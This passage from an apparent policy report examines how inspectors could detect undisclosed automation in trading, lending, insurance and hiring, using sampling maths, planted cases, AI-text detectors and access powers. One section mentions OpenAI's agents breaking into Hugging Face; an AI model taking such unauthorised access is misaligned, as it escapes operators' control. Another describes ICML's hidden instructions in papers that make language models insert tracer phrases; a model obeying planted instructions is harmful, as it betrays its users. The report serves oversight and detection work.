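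They first classified firms, using company websites, press articles, industry events and sometimes discussions with supervisors. They identified 20 of 394 groups as high-frequency traders and counted all of those groups' trading as high-frequency. They then classified behaviour, counting all of a firm's trading in a share as high-frequency if the fastest 10% of its order changes and cancellations in that share took less than 100 milliseconds. The table shows the proportion of the total value traded that each method attributed to high-frequency trading.

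| Who traded | By type of firm | By lifetime of orders |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency specialists | 24% | 19% |
| Investment banks | 0% | 22% |
| Other firms | 0% | 2% |
| Total | 24% | 43% |

Investment banks account for most of the gap. They traded 61% of total value and ran fast programs alongside slower trading for clients. The first method counted none of their trading because high-frequency trading was not their main business. On the Spanish exchange, which had no specialist firms as direct members, the first method gave 0% and the second gave 32%.

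Bouveret and colleagues treated 24% as a lower bound on the high-frequency share and 43% as a likely upper bound. If at least a tenth of a bank's order changes in a stock are fast enough, the second method counts all of the bank's trading in that stock, including slow trades for pension funds. Closing auctions give an idea of the size of this error, because high-frequency firms tend to avoid them. The first method put these firms' share of the auctions at 3%, while the second put it at 32%. The second method's total also depended on the speed threshold, rising from 37% at 50 milliseconds to 60% at 500.

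The result depended as much on the unit of counting as on the method. The specialist firms accounted for 24% of the value traded, 30% of the trades and 58% of the orders. These shares differ because the firms send many small orders and cancel most of them. A delegation cap on the number of automated decisions would have the same problem, because one human choice can become 50 automated orders.

The researchers could have reduced the overcount by separating banks' own trading from their trading for clients, but the data field that recorded this distinction was too poor in quality to use.

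### Catching a false label

Suppose an account marks all its orders as manual, but replaces its order four milliseconds after each move in a contract's price, 300 times in a morning. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a change on a screen, so a program must be sending the orders. An exchange can detect this because it knows when the price moved and when the order arrived, whereas a tester who times a platform's replies to reported posts cannot see when the moderator started work.

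Investigators who use speed to identify automated orders should measure the time between a price change and the sender's reaction. The time between an order and its match partly reflects how fast the other trader was. Haynes and Roberts point out that manual orders can appear among the fastest trades, because a program may trade against a person's order the moment it arrives.

Investigators can also look at message volume. A 2013 German law uses more than two messages a second, or 75,000 in a trading day, as one criterion for high-frequency trading. Over an eight-and-a-half-hour day, 75,000 messages averages about five every two seconds, which no trader could type.

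The speed of cancellations can be a useful sign of automation. In the ESMA data, the specialist firms changed or cancelled 40% of their orders within 0.2 seconds, while investment banks took five seconds to change or cancel the same share. The ratio of orders to trades is a weaker sign. Some specialist firms sent about three orders per trade and others more than 60, and a slow program that updates its prices every ten minutes can also have a high ratio.

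The simplest check uses trader identifiers. CME requires each person to use their own identifier, and a team running an automated system may send only automated orders under its identifier. If an order under a team's identifier is labeled manual, either the label or the identifier is wrong, and a database search will find the mismatch.

None of these checks would catch a program that trades twice a day at a human pace. EU firms have a reason to hide such programs, since the special rules on testing algorithms and on automatic pre-trade checks do not apply to non-algorithmic trading. ESMA warns that firms may under-report their algorithms, especially those built into an outside supplier's software. It encourages national regulators to use the briefing in on-site inspections. An inspector could compare the firm's documentation of its algorithms with the algorithm codes on its orders, which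 the exchange holds. An undocumented code would show that the firm's inventory is incomplete. If the firm marks a program's orders as manual and leaves the program out of its documentation, the inspector would have to trace some "manual" orders back to whatever produced them.

### Fines

CME publishes its disciplinary cases, unlike most bank and insurance examiners. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices* counted 846 notices for violations of all kinds from 2018 to 2024, including 122 in 2024. The cases closest to mislabelling automation involve trader identifiers, and there is no well-known fine for a false manual-order indicator alone.

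In March and April 2016, Xiaofen Li traded silver futures using an automated system with a set strategy, while placing manual orders on the opposite side of the market under the same identifier. CME's guidance required separate identifiers for automated and manual orders, except when a trader used spreading software that was secondary to manual trading. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2017) records a $15,000 fine and a five-day suspension. Li settled without admitting or denying the violation.

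Traders can also defeat the checks by misusing identifiers. Between October and November 2015, a trader used colleagues' identifiers to enter large orders in share-index futures without intending to trade. The trader was fined $100,000 and suspended for three months, the National Law Review reported. The trader had also refused to answer some of the exchange's questions. In a later case, Andrew Middlebrooks was charged with letting an employee enter orders under his identifier from May to July 2021 and with failing to supervise the employee. He was fined $100,000, according to FX News Group's *Trader to pay $100k fine for violations of CME rules*. Neither case was about automation, but when two people share an identifier, their orders can look like those of one implausibly fast trader. A program that uses several people's identifiers can also look like a group of ordinary traders.

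A count of fines under Rule 536.B would overstate how often the exchange punishes false automation labels, because the rule covers every required field, from price to account number. CME Group's *Notice of Summary Fine* (2022), against the firm Futures International, cites all of these fields and a separate rule on orders that combine several customers' trades.

### Loans, claims and job applications

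A lender could copy much of this. Its software could label each application at the moment of decision, recording separately who proposed the outcome and who decided it, with timestamps that staff cannot change. An inspector could then calculate the automated share from individual cases instead of relying on an annual total. If the label followed ESMA's treatment of approvals, the lender could not lower its automated count by having officers click "approve".

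A firm cannot trade on an exchange without sending it an order, so the exchange's record of orders is complete for that market, even if the automation labels are wrong. Inspectors have no equivalent record for most loan, claims and hiring decisions. These stay inside the firm, which writes both the label and the log an inspector would check it against. Some of these decisions leave outside records, such as a credit bureau's log of inquiries, but those rarely show how the firm decided.

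Exchanges also record only the orders that firms send, so they have no record of trades that a program evaluated and rejected. In lending, insurance and hiring, regulators usually most want to check the refusals, so a similar system for those fields would have to record every application when it arrives, before any decision is made.

Tests of speed would also be weaker for lending. A market price changes many times a minute and everyone receives the new price at nearly the same moment, so an exchange can measure thousands of reactions by one trader. A loan officer handles each application once. The best substitute for a reaction time is how long the officer had the file open, which only the lender records.

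A standard format is also expensive, even for something as uniform as a trade. Running the EU's three main transaction-reporting systems costs an estimated €1 billion to €4.2 billion a year, according to *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) found that supervisors use the data extensively, including to detect market abuse, but that firms often report the same transaction more than once under different definitions. ESMA has proposed replacing the three systems with one, which would start no earlier than the second half of 2031.

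## How hidden automation can be found

A futures exchange that checks automation labels starts from a complete record of orders, which the trading firm did not write. In the other cases, examiners mostly started from the firm's own lists, answers or documents. The table compares what they tested, what they used and who first revealed a problem.

| Case | Claim tested | Starting point | Evidence used | Undisclosed automation or nominal sign-off found? | Who found it first |
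|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank model reviews | The bank's models work and the bank controls them | The bank's model inventory | Validation reports, interviews, recalculated scores, loan files | Nothing public, because findings are confidential | Unknown |
| Foreclosure affidavits | Signers knew the facts they swore to | Foreclosure files and servicers' self-assessments | Interviews, self-assessments, staffing | Nominal sign-off, at most of the 14 servicers | Borrowers' lawyers |
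| Health insurance claims | A person decides on denials | The insurer's answers to a questionnaire | Model counts, labels, accounts of human review | Nothing public from the 2026 pilot; batch sign-off at Cigna, which argued that the claims needed no individual review | Reporters |
| Audits of X | X's disclosures on automation are accurate, and staff decide complaints | X's documents and staff | Interviews, templates, complaint records | No | Researchers found contradictions in X's figures, but not their cause |
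| New York hiring software | Employers that use covered tools publish a bias audit | Employers that had already published one | The published audits | No undeclared tool; at least 17 potential violations of other kinds | State auditors |
| Futures orders | Each order carries the right label | The exchange's record of every order | Timestamps, message volume, trader identifiers | No well-known fine for a false label alone | The exchange |

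Nominal sign-off at the mortgage servicers and at Cigna came to light because people who had done the work described it or company records showed how long it took. Lawyers and reporters found it before regulators did. The table can't show how often bank and insurance examiners uncover such cases, because their findings are confidential.

### How many files to read

Examiners usually begin by drawing files. Suppose that software made a share p of the decisions a firm reports as human. If an examiner draws one file at random, the chance that a person really decided it is 1 − p. For n files, the chance that a person decided all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The examiner picks b, the risk of missing every hidden case that they are willing to accept, and needs a sample large enough that

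(1 − p)^n ≤ b

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(b). Because ln(1 − p) is a negative number, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(b) / ln(1 − p)

If automation is hidden in 5% of files, an examiner needs a random sample of 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, rounded up). If it is hidden in 1% of files, the examiner needs 299. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a booklet for bank examiners, uses the same formula and gives these sample sizes.

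| Share of hidden cases | 10% risk of missing all | 5% risk | 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 3% | 76 | 99 | 152 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |

The formula does not depend on how many decisions the firm makes, so if the examiner draws the files at random, 59 work as well for a lender with ten million decisions as for one with 10,000.

If inspectors sample 59 files and find none automated, they can conclude only that the hidden share is probably below 5%. Finding one automated file raises the upper limit to 7.79%, and finding two raises it to 10.29%. The OCC booklet warns that examiners cannot rule out every exception unless they test every item, so sampling can't confirm a firm's claim that it uses no AI.

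The formula also assumes that the examiner recognises every hidden case in the sample. If the examiner recognises only a fraction r, the effective share is p × r. When the hidden share is 5% and the examiner spots one hidden case in five, the effective share is 1%, and the sample must grow from 59 files to 299. For the insurer whose software alone made one denial in every thousand, the same recognition rate raises the sample from about 3,000 files to about 15,000. Recognition was also the problem in the foreclosure review, so reading more than 2,800 files would not have helped much.

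Examiners can check far fewer files if they have some idea where to look. Suppose software secretly decided 500 of a lender's 10,000 applications, all of them among the 1,000 that arrived at weekends. Examiners drawing at random from all 10,000 would need 59 files to be 95% sure of including a hidden case. If they drew only from the weekend applications, they would need five, because half of those are hidden cases. The OCC booklet has a similar example. Examiners sample 31 loans from three sales channels and find two exceptions, both among the five loans from the smallest channel. They may then draw a new sample from that channel alone.

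### Decisions missing from the list

In the formula, p is hidden cases as a share of the list from which the examiner draws. If the firm leaves those cases off the list, p is zero, and the chance of missing them all, (1 − p)^n, is 1 however large the sample size n is.

The insurer in the earlier example filed 1,500 automated payment cuts as "adjustments", so they were not on its list of 10,000 denials. If they had been, they would have made up 13% of the entries, and a random sample of 22 files would probably have included at least one.

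To find the cuts, the examiner needs a different list. The OCC booklet suggests looking for problem loans a bank hasn't recognised by sampling the loans it regards as sound. To check a bank's reports, examiners can draw a sample from all its loans and trace each sampled loan to the report where it belongs. An insurance examiner could likewise start from every claim the insurer received and follow each to its outcome.

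Hidden cases make up a smaller share of a longer list. If the insurer received 200,000 claims, the 1,500 cuts are 0.75% of them, and the examiner needs 398 files instead of 22. The examiner could shorten the list again by keeping only the claims that the insurer did not pay in full. Payment records would identify these claims regardless of how the insurer labels them.

### When the examiner misjudges files

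To enforce a delegation cap, an inspector has to measure the automated share of decisions, not just find one hidden case. Suppose an inspector reads a random sample of a lender's applications and sorts each decision as automated or human, perhaps by how long an officer had the file open. The inspector will mistake some automated decisions for human ones and some human decisions, such as an experienced officer's quick approval, for automated ones.

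Let s be the true automated share, d the detection rate (the proportion of automated decisions that the inspector identifies) and f the false-alarm rate (the proportion of human decisions that the inspector wrongly calls automated). Then

observed share = s × d + (1 − s) × f

Suppose a lender automates 55% of its decisions under a 50% cap, and an inspector correctly flags 70% of the automated decisions but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. The inspector would flag 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 40.75% of all decisions, so the lender would appear to be about nine points under the cap when it is five points over.

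When the true share of automated decisions is low, the inspector overestimates it instead. A lender that automates nothing would appear to automate 5%. One that automates 1% would appear to automate 5.65%, and humans would have made about seven in eight of the decisions the inspector called automated. False alarms therefore matter most when the legal limit is near zero, and missed cases when it is high.

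Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − f) / (d − f)

In this example, the corrected share is (40.75 − 5) / (70 − 5), or 55%. The correction works only if the inspector knows the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f, and small errors in either can change the verdict. An inspector who believed the detection rate was 80% would calculate a share of 47.7% and pass the lender, while one who believed it was 60% would calculate 65%. If d and f are equal, the inspector flags automated and human decisions at the same rate, so the formula divides by zero.

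To measure the two rates, the inspector needs cases where it is certain whether software or an officer made the decision. The lender could run 200 applications through its software with nobody involved, while officers decide another 200 with inspectors watching. A second inspector, who doesn't know which is which, then sorts all 400. But a detection rate of 70% from 200 cases is uncertain by about six points either way, and this alone would put the lender's corrected share anywhere from 50% to 61%.

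The correction also increases sampling error. An inspector who judged every file correctly would need about 380 files to measure the lender's share to within five percentage points. With these error rates, the inspector would need about 880, even if they knew both rates exactly.

The test cases must also resemble the hidden ones. A lender could hide automation by adding random delays before automated decisions, but omit them from the cases it prepares for the inspector. The inspector would then overestimate the detection rate, which would make the corrected share too low.

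### Planted cases

Inspectors can avoid some of these difficulties by giving reviewers cases with a known answer. Suppose the lender's software recommends declining an application because it has read a monthly income of $6,000 as $600, while the payslip in the file shows the right figure. An officer who opens the file should notice the error. With the lender's help, the inspector adds ten such applications to an officer's queue over a few weeks, among several thousand real ones. An officer who accepts the recommendations without checking the files will decline all ten.

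Airport security tests screeners by adding fake weapons to their X-ray images, a practice known as threat-image projection. If a screener flags one, the system reveals that it was fake. It also records the ones the screener misses, so supervisors learn how often each person spots a threat during normal work. A lender that planted fake applications in the same way would have to intercept them before any letter or credit report went out.

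Ten cases can be enough to identify an officer who isn't reading. An officer who usually catches 80% of such errors would catch two or fewer out of ten with a probability of

0.2^10 + 10 × 0.8 × 0.2^9 + 45 × 0.8^2 × 0.2^8

The three terms are the chances of catching none, one and two, and they add up to about 0.008%, so a careful officer is very unlikely to score two or lower through bad luck. Middling scores are harder to interpret. The same officer would catch five or fewer about 3.3% of the time, so among 50 equally careful officers, one or two would probably score that badly by chance. An inspector should retest anyone who scores in this range before drawing a conclusion.

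The 80% needs a basis, because careful people can miss more than one might expect. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, mention an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted, even though the reviewers may have read the paper with some care. An inspector should first give experienced colleagues plenty of time with the planted cases, and keep only the ones they nearly always catch.

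The language model GPT-4 could identify certain flaws of this kind. This suggests that if a reviewer reliably catches errors that people almost always miss, software may be doing the review. Nobody in these cases has tried this as a further test.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), already suggests something similar to firms. Its audit guidance, *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO also expects firms to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. An inspector could look up the planted cases in that log and see whether the reasons mention the payslip.

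A low score on planted cases shows that the review fails to catch errors, but not why. The officer may be rushed, may trust the software too much, or may have a script that clicks "approve". The timing of the clicks can help distinguish a script from a person. Planted cases are also useless against a system that never sends its decisions to a reviewer. A lender that knows which applications are planted can warn its staff, so the inspector should choose the errors and the dates and tell as few people as possible.

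### Hidden marks at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a scientific conference, has carried out one of the best-documented searches for undisclosed AI use. It received more than 24,000 papers in 2026, which other researchers reviewed. Some reviewers were barred from using language models at all. Others could use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. According to the organisers' account, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), everyone under the ban had either chosen it or said that either rule was fine.

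The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. To each paper's PDF they added an instruction, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases. The organisers searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had merely noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

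The organisers flagged 795 reviews for language model use, all by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use the models. For 51 of these reviewers, more than half of their reviews were flagged. The conference requires many authors to review other people's papers in return for having their own considered, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing on those terms. The organisers rejected 497 papers that these 398 had submitted and deleted the flagged reviews.

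With penalties like these, false accusations were the main worry. The chance of drawing any given pair of phrases was below one in ten billion, and the organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 0.0001. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, explain in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* why the phrases have to be random. A test for machine-like style will repeatedly flag anyone who happens to write that way, whereas the risk of a false match with random phrases doesn't depend on how people write.

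The method misses far more reviews than it wrongly flags. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues found that over 94% of their marked reviews kept the mark even after another model paraphrased them. But the organisers warned that they might catch only the most careless users, because a reviewer can remove the instruction or put the chatbot's points into their own words. The method was also publicly known for almost the whole review period.

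Kim and colleagues report two other measurements for reviewers or papers under the ban. They surveyed reviewers anonymously after the conference and ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

| Method | What it counted | Result under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Reviews containing both phrases, out of about 53,000 | 1.5% |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who said they had used a language model, out of 732 | 22.5% |
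| Pangram | Sampled reviews that it classed as AI-generated or mixed | 47.8% |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing. The survey counts people, including anyone who used a chatbot once to fix a sentence. Pangram's figure includes reviews that a person wrote and a model polished, and some of its labels will be wrong. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 1.5% to 22.5%.

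The hidden marks also show how the correction formula can fail. An inspector who took the 80% from the organisers' tests as the detection rate and assumed no false alarms would get a corrected share of 1.5% / 0.8, or about 1.9%. But the 80% applies only to reviewers who upload the file and paste the answer. The survey suggests that most users did something else, and for them the detection rate was close to zero.

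The marks show that a model read the paper and that some of the model's text ended up in the review, but not who formed the judgement. The same test flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the looser rule, where uploading a paper could be legitimate, and the organisers took no action on the flagged reviews.

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026. According to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026), the phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person might well write unprompted. One reviewer, Sören Auer, saw the instructions when he converted a PDF to a Word document. He initially rejected and flagged the paper because he thought its authors were trying to cheat, but withdrew the flag after finding hidden instructions in a second paper. He argued that traps that presume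 bad faith damage the trust reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, called hidden prompts "viable and feasible".

An inspector could hide a similar instruction in a résumé or in a letter supporting an insurance claim. This could test a firm's statement that it uses no AI, since a single reply containing the requested phrase would disprove it. The method would work only where the firm replies in free text, and most rejections are standard letters. It also works only on language models. Cigna's software compared two codes, and a credit scorecard adds up points, so neither would follow a written instruction.

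### Recognising text that AI wrote

Detectors such as Pangram classify text by its wording, so they don't need a hidden mark. They now do very well on easy material. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on 200 texts written by people and 200 unedited texts from a language model, and neither detector made an error.

Text that people and models produce together is harder to classify. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. The human reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots, and the researchers had language models write or polish the others. Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews, GPTZero 95.8%, and the best free detector 70%. Pangram flagged none of the purely human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%.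 But Pangram classed 3.1% of the human reviews that a model had only polished as AI-written, and GPTZero 3.4%. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a false-alarm rate of 3% could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations.

Results also depend heavily on how much the model changed the text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve the prose of abstracts from published papers. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector flagged any of the original 2013–15 abstracts. Karr and colleagues' prompt asked for at least some rewriting, whereas Saha and colleagues told the model to keep the structure and meaning, which may explain much of the difference between their results.

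A firm that wants to hide its use of AI can also pay for software that disguises it. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written abstracts through a commercial tool called Undetectable AI, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. Saha and colleagues disguised fully AI-written reviews by a different method, and Pangram still classed 92.8% of them as AI-written or mixed. An inspector therefore can't apply a detection rate from one study to a firm's letters without knowing whether and how the firm disguised them. If AI wrote 55% of the letters and the firm disguised those with a tool as effective as Undetectable AI, detectors would flag about 2% of all the letters.

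Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only who or what wrote the text, not how the decision was made. A claims reviewer may study a case for half an hour and have a chatbot write the letter, or software may deny the claim instantly and send a letter that a lawyer wrote years ago. A detector is more useful for checking the notes in which reviewers explain their decisions. If an insurer's doctors are supposed to write their own reasons and a detector classes most of them as AI-written, the inspector should ask the doctors how they work.

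### Insiders and complaints

Staff know whether they read the files, and some will disclose it. Jeffrey Stephan described under oath how he signed affidavits, and former Cigna doctors talked to reporters. In an anonymous survey of ICML reviewers, 165 of the 732 respondents who were banned from using a language model admitted using one. An inspector could ask a lender's loan officers the same question, ideally without the lender seeing the answers.

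Such a survey has its own distortions. Only about 1,500 of nearly 20,000 people answered the ICML survey, and the organisers excluded anyone they had already caught. Reviewers who had won the conference's top award were overrepresented, though adjusting for this barely changed the result. Nearly 10% weren't sure which rule they had been under. Still, many who broke the rules blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed, and knowing such reasons would help an inspector decide whether a firm planned its nominal sign-offs or let them develop.

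Staff may fear that the inspector can trace their answers, but a coin toss can protect them. Each officer tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth is, and answers honestly on tails, so the inspector cannot tell which "yes" is an admission. Suppose 60% answer "yes" when asked whether they have approved applications without reading them. About 50 points of that come from the officers who tossed heads. The other ten come from the half who answered honestly, so roughly 20% of officers have done it. This is the misclassification formula with a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, which the inspector knows because they chose the method that sets them.

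Managers sometimes describe automated decisions without realising they are automated. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO talked to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment, many of them without realising it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who "rubber-stamped" the rejection of candidates whom software had marked red. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. An employer could describe this process honestly while believing that a person makes the decisions, so inspectors should ask managers to walk through one rejection step by step before asking whether it was automated.

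Complaints are useful because they come from outside the firm. The OCC's booklet lists them among the things examiners should consider when choosing what to sample. They are a poor measure of how common a practice is, since people rarely know that software was involved and many don't bother to object. But a single patient's letter about a payment cut missing from the insurer's list of denials shows that the list is incomplete, which inspectors couldn't discover by sampling files from the list, however many they checked.

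## What access a cap on AI decisions would need

A regulator enforcing a delegation cap would have to find out how many decisions are missing from a firm's list, not just that some are. The access this requires depends on what the cap limits.

### Three forms of cap

| Cap | What the inspector must count | Records that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on automating one class of decision, such as denying medical care | Automated decisions in that class, which should be zero | Every refusal or reduction the firm sent out, under whatever name, with evidence that a person considered it |
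| A maximum share, such as 40% of claims decisions | Automated decisions and all decisions | A log of every case received, showing who or what proposed the outcome and who or what decided it |
| A maximum yearly rise in the share, such as five percentage points | Automated decisions and all decisions, in two years, by the same rules | The same log for both years, unaltered, with a note of any change in definitions |

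Inspectors can rarely prove that a firm automates none of its decisions, but a legislature could make a ban easier to enforce by requiring a record of each decision. If the law forbids an insurer to send a denial without a log entry showing which doctor opened the patient's file and for how long, an inspector only has to show that the entry is missing, not that software made the denial. A computer can check every denial for an entry in minutes, though this would not catch a doctor who opens each file without reading it.

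A regulator that caps the automated share has to choose a unit, such as claims or dollars. An insurer could have its staff decide 60,000 claims of $100 each and software decide 40,000 claims of $5,000 each. Software would then decide 40% of the claims, which account for 97% of the money. A regulator that cares most about large claims would have to cap the share of money or set a separate cap for each size of claim, and the log would have to include the amounts.

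A limit on the yearly rise in automation, similar to the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose for technology in general, gives firms a reason to overstate how much they automate at the start. A lender that automates 20% of its decisions one year and 35% the next breaks a limit of five percentage points, but it appears to comply if it declares 32% and then 36%. In the first year, the inspector would therefore have to look for decisions that a person made but the lender calls automated.

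Errors in judging files also affect this cap differently. If the inspector identifies 70% of automated decisions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones in both years, then

observed rise = true rise × (70% − 5%)

The lender's 15-point rise would look like 9.75 points, still over the limit. But if the lender gets better at hiding automation and the detection rate falls to 45% in the second year, the inspector would flag 18% of decisions in the first year and 19% in the second, so the measured rise would almost disappear.

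### Eleven kinds of access

The table runs roughly from the weakest access to the strongest.

| Access | Evasion it can expose | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Answers that contradict each other or last year's | A consistent false answer |
| Documents | A declaration that conflicts with the firm's own policies, contracts or minutes | Practice that departs from the paperwork |
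| Interviews under oath | Nominal sign-off that staff know about | Automation that staff don't know about |
| File samples | Approvals of files with obvious errors or no review notes | Cases missing from the list |
| Full decision record | Padding, relabelling and approvals in implausible bursts | Cases the firm never logged, and false entries |
| Read-only use of live systems | Logs that the firm tidies up later, and decisions made while no reviewer is logged in | Systems the firm doesn't show |
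| Model and code access | Rules that decide cases alone, and code that adds delays or fills in a reviewer's name | Other software, or a different version from the one in use |
| Suppliers' usage and billing records | AI tools missing from the inventory, and more use than the firm declared | Models the firm runs on its own computers |
| Staffing records | More human decisions than the staff had time to make | Nominal sign-off by staff who had enough time |
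| Unannounced entry | Staff or screens that the firm arranged for the visit | Work done at another site |
| Planted cases | Reviewers who don't read what they approve | Cases that never reach a reviewer, unless the inspector submits them as an ordinary customer would |

The order is approximate, because a firm that can falsify its whole decision record may be unable to change a supplier's invoice. The first seven rows depend mainly on material the firm holds or controls.

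Access to code is poorly suited to counting automated decisions, because code shows what the software can do, not how many cases it decided last year. The inspector also needs to know that the firm was running that code. They can check this with a hash, a short string calculated from a file. The hash changes if anyone edits the file, so if the hash of the code the inspector read matches that of the code on the live server, the two are identical. Even then, the cut-off scores may be in a separate settings table that a manager can change in seconds, so the inspector also needs that table's history.

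Time also limits what inspectors can do with access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators of AI models often have limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. An understaffed inspectorate checking a cap on automation could also end up relying on AI agents for much of its analysis.

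### An insurer that declares 35%

Suppose an insurer reports 100,000 claims decisions a year under a 40% cap. It declares that software made 35,000 of them and that staff made the other 65,000 without AI. In fact, software made 9,000 of those 65,000, and for each one a script entered a reviewer's name and held the file open for ten minutes. The software also rejected 6,000 claims as "incomplete" when they arrived, which the insurer does not count as decisions.

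The insurer's questionnaire and policies support the 35% figure. Its reviewers can truthfully swear that they read every claim they receive, because they never see the 9,000 claims. Every file in a sample has a name and a plausible reading time, and so does every entry in the full record.

The first doubt comes from staffing records, which show that the insurer employs seven reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year, or 11,200 hours in total. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, they had time for 56,000 claims, which is 9,000 short. But this result depends heavily on the assumed review time. At 11 minutes, they could have reviewed about 61,100 claims, and the automated share would be 38.9%, within the cap. Reviewers may also slow down while an inspector is timing them.

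The company that supplies the AI software charges for each claim the software processes, and its invoices cover 50,000 claims instead of 35,000. The difference could have an innocent explanation, such as test runs, so the inspector checks the supplier's usage log, which gives a time and claim number for each run, against the insurer's record. The inspector finds 9,000 runs on claims that the insurer reported as decided by staff without AI, and 6,000 on claims missing from the record. The insurer might say that its reviewers used the software for a second opinion, which would make those 9,000 decisions augmented. The inspector could test this by asking the reviewers under oath whether they ever saw such an opinion.

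Hospitals and doctors in the United States send most claims electronically, often through clearinghouses, companies that check claims and pass them to insurers. If all this insurer's claims come that way, the clearinghouses' logs contain 106,000 of them. These logs are the closest equivalent to an exchange's record of orders, because the insurer does not write them. The inspector would still have to remove duplicates and claims that a hospital corrected and resent.

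| | Automated | All decisions | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the insurer declares | 35,000 | 100,000 | 35.0% |
| With the 9,000 that software decided under a reviewer's name | 44,000 | 100,000 | 44.0% |
| With the 6,000 "incomplete" claims as well | 50,000 | 106,000 | 47.2% |

If the insurer ran the model on its own computers, there would be no supplier's log. The clearinghouses would still reveal the 6,000 missing claims, but adding only those would give 41,000 out of 106,000, or 38.7%, and the insurer would pass. The inspector's best remaining option might be to submit planted claims through a cooperating hospital, with errors that any reader would notice, and check whether the insurer catches them.

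The regulator needs the power to demand records from companies it may not supervise, much as US bank regulators can under the Bank Service Company Act.

### What inspectors can already demand

US bank examiners can use many of the eleven kinds of access, and the DSA lets the European Commission enter the largest platforms' premises and require explanations from them. The AI Act's inspection powers cover more industries. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products against EU law, "full access" to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test a high-risk system. They can get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. Article 74 builds on a 2019 regulation on product checks, which provides for unannounced inspections,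 entry to business premises and buying products under a cover identity.

Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but most of the duties it would enforce do not apply yet. The EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as credit scoring and hiring from that date to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028.

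Even then, the Act would be a poor tool for enforcing a cap. Its right to full access applies to the provider, the company that developed the system, but the firm using the system usually holds the decision records. Firms that use high-risk systems will have to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, which is too short to compare one year with the next. The Act also does not require the logs to record whether a person considered each case. Its list of high-risk uses omits private insurers' decisions on claims, though it includes health insurance pricing.

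In the EU, data protection authorities may be better placed to get the access a cap would need. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives them access to all the personal data and information they need for their tasks, and to a firm's premises and equipment under national procedural rules. Claims and loan files are personal data. But these authorities enforce rules about individuals' rights, and those rules don't limit the share of decisions a firm can automate.

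### Secrets, security, privacy and cost

Firms will object that inspectors could leak trade secrets. This objection is stronger against access to code than against access to the records needed to count decisions. Those records need only include each case's number, dates and outcome, and who or what decided it, none of which shows how the model works. The objection is strongest for AI companies, whose records of AI use could show competitors how they do research.

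A copy of every claim would also attract thieves. The US bank agencies addressed a similar worry in July 2026 in the OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026), which describes a coordinated way to identify highly sensitive material in examination requests and options for collecting and storing less of it. The agencies also committed to telling a bank about a material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours, subject to legal considerations. Inspectors enforcing a cap could read the log on the firm's systems and take away only its hash. If the firm later changed an entry, the hash would no longer match. This would protect a two-year comparison, but it wouldn't help if the log was false to begin with.

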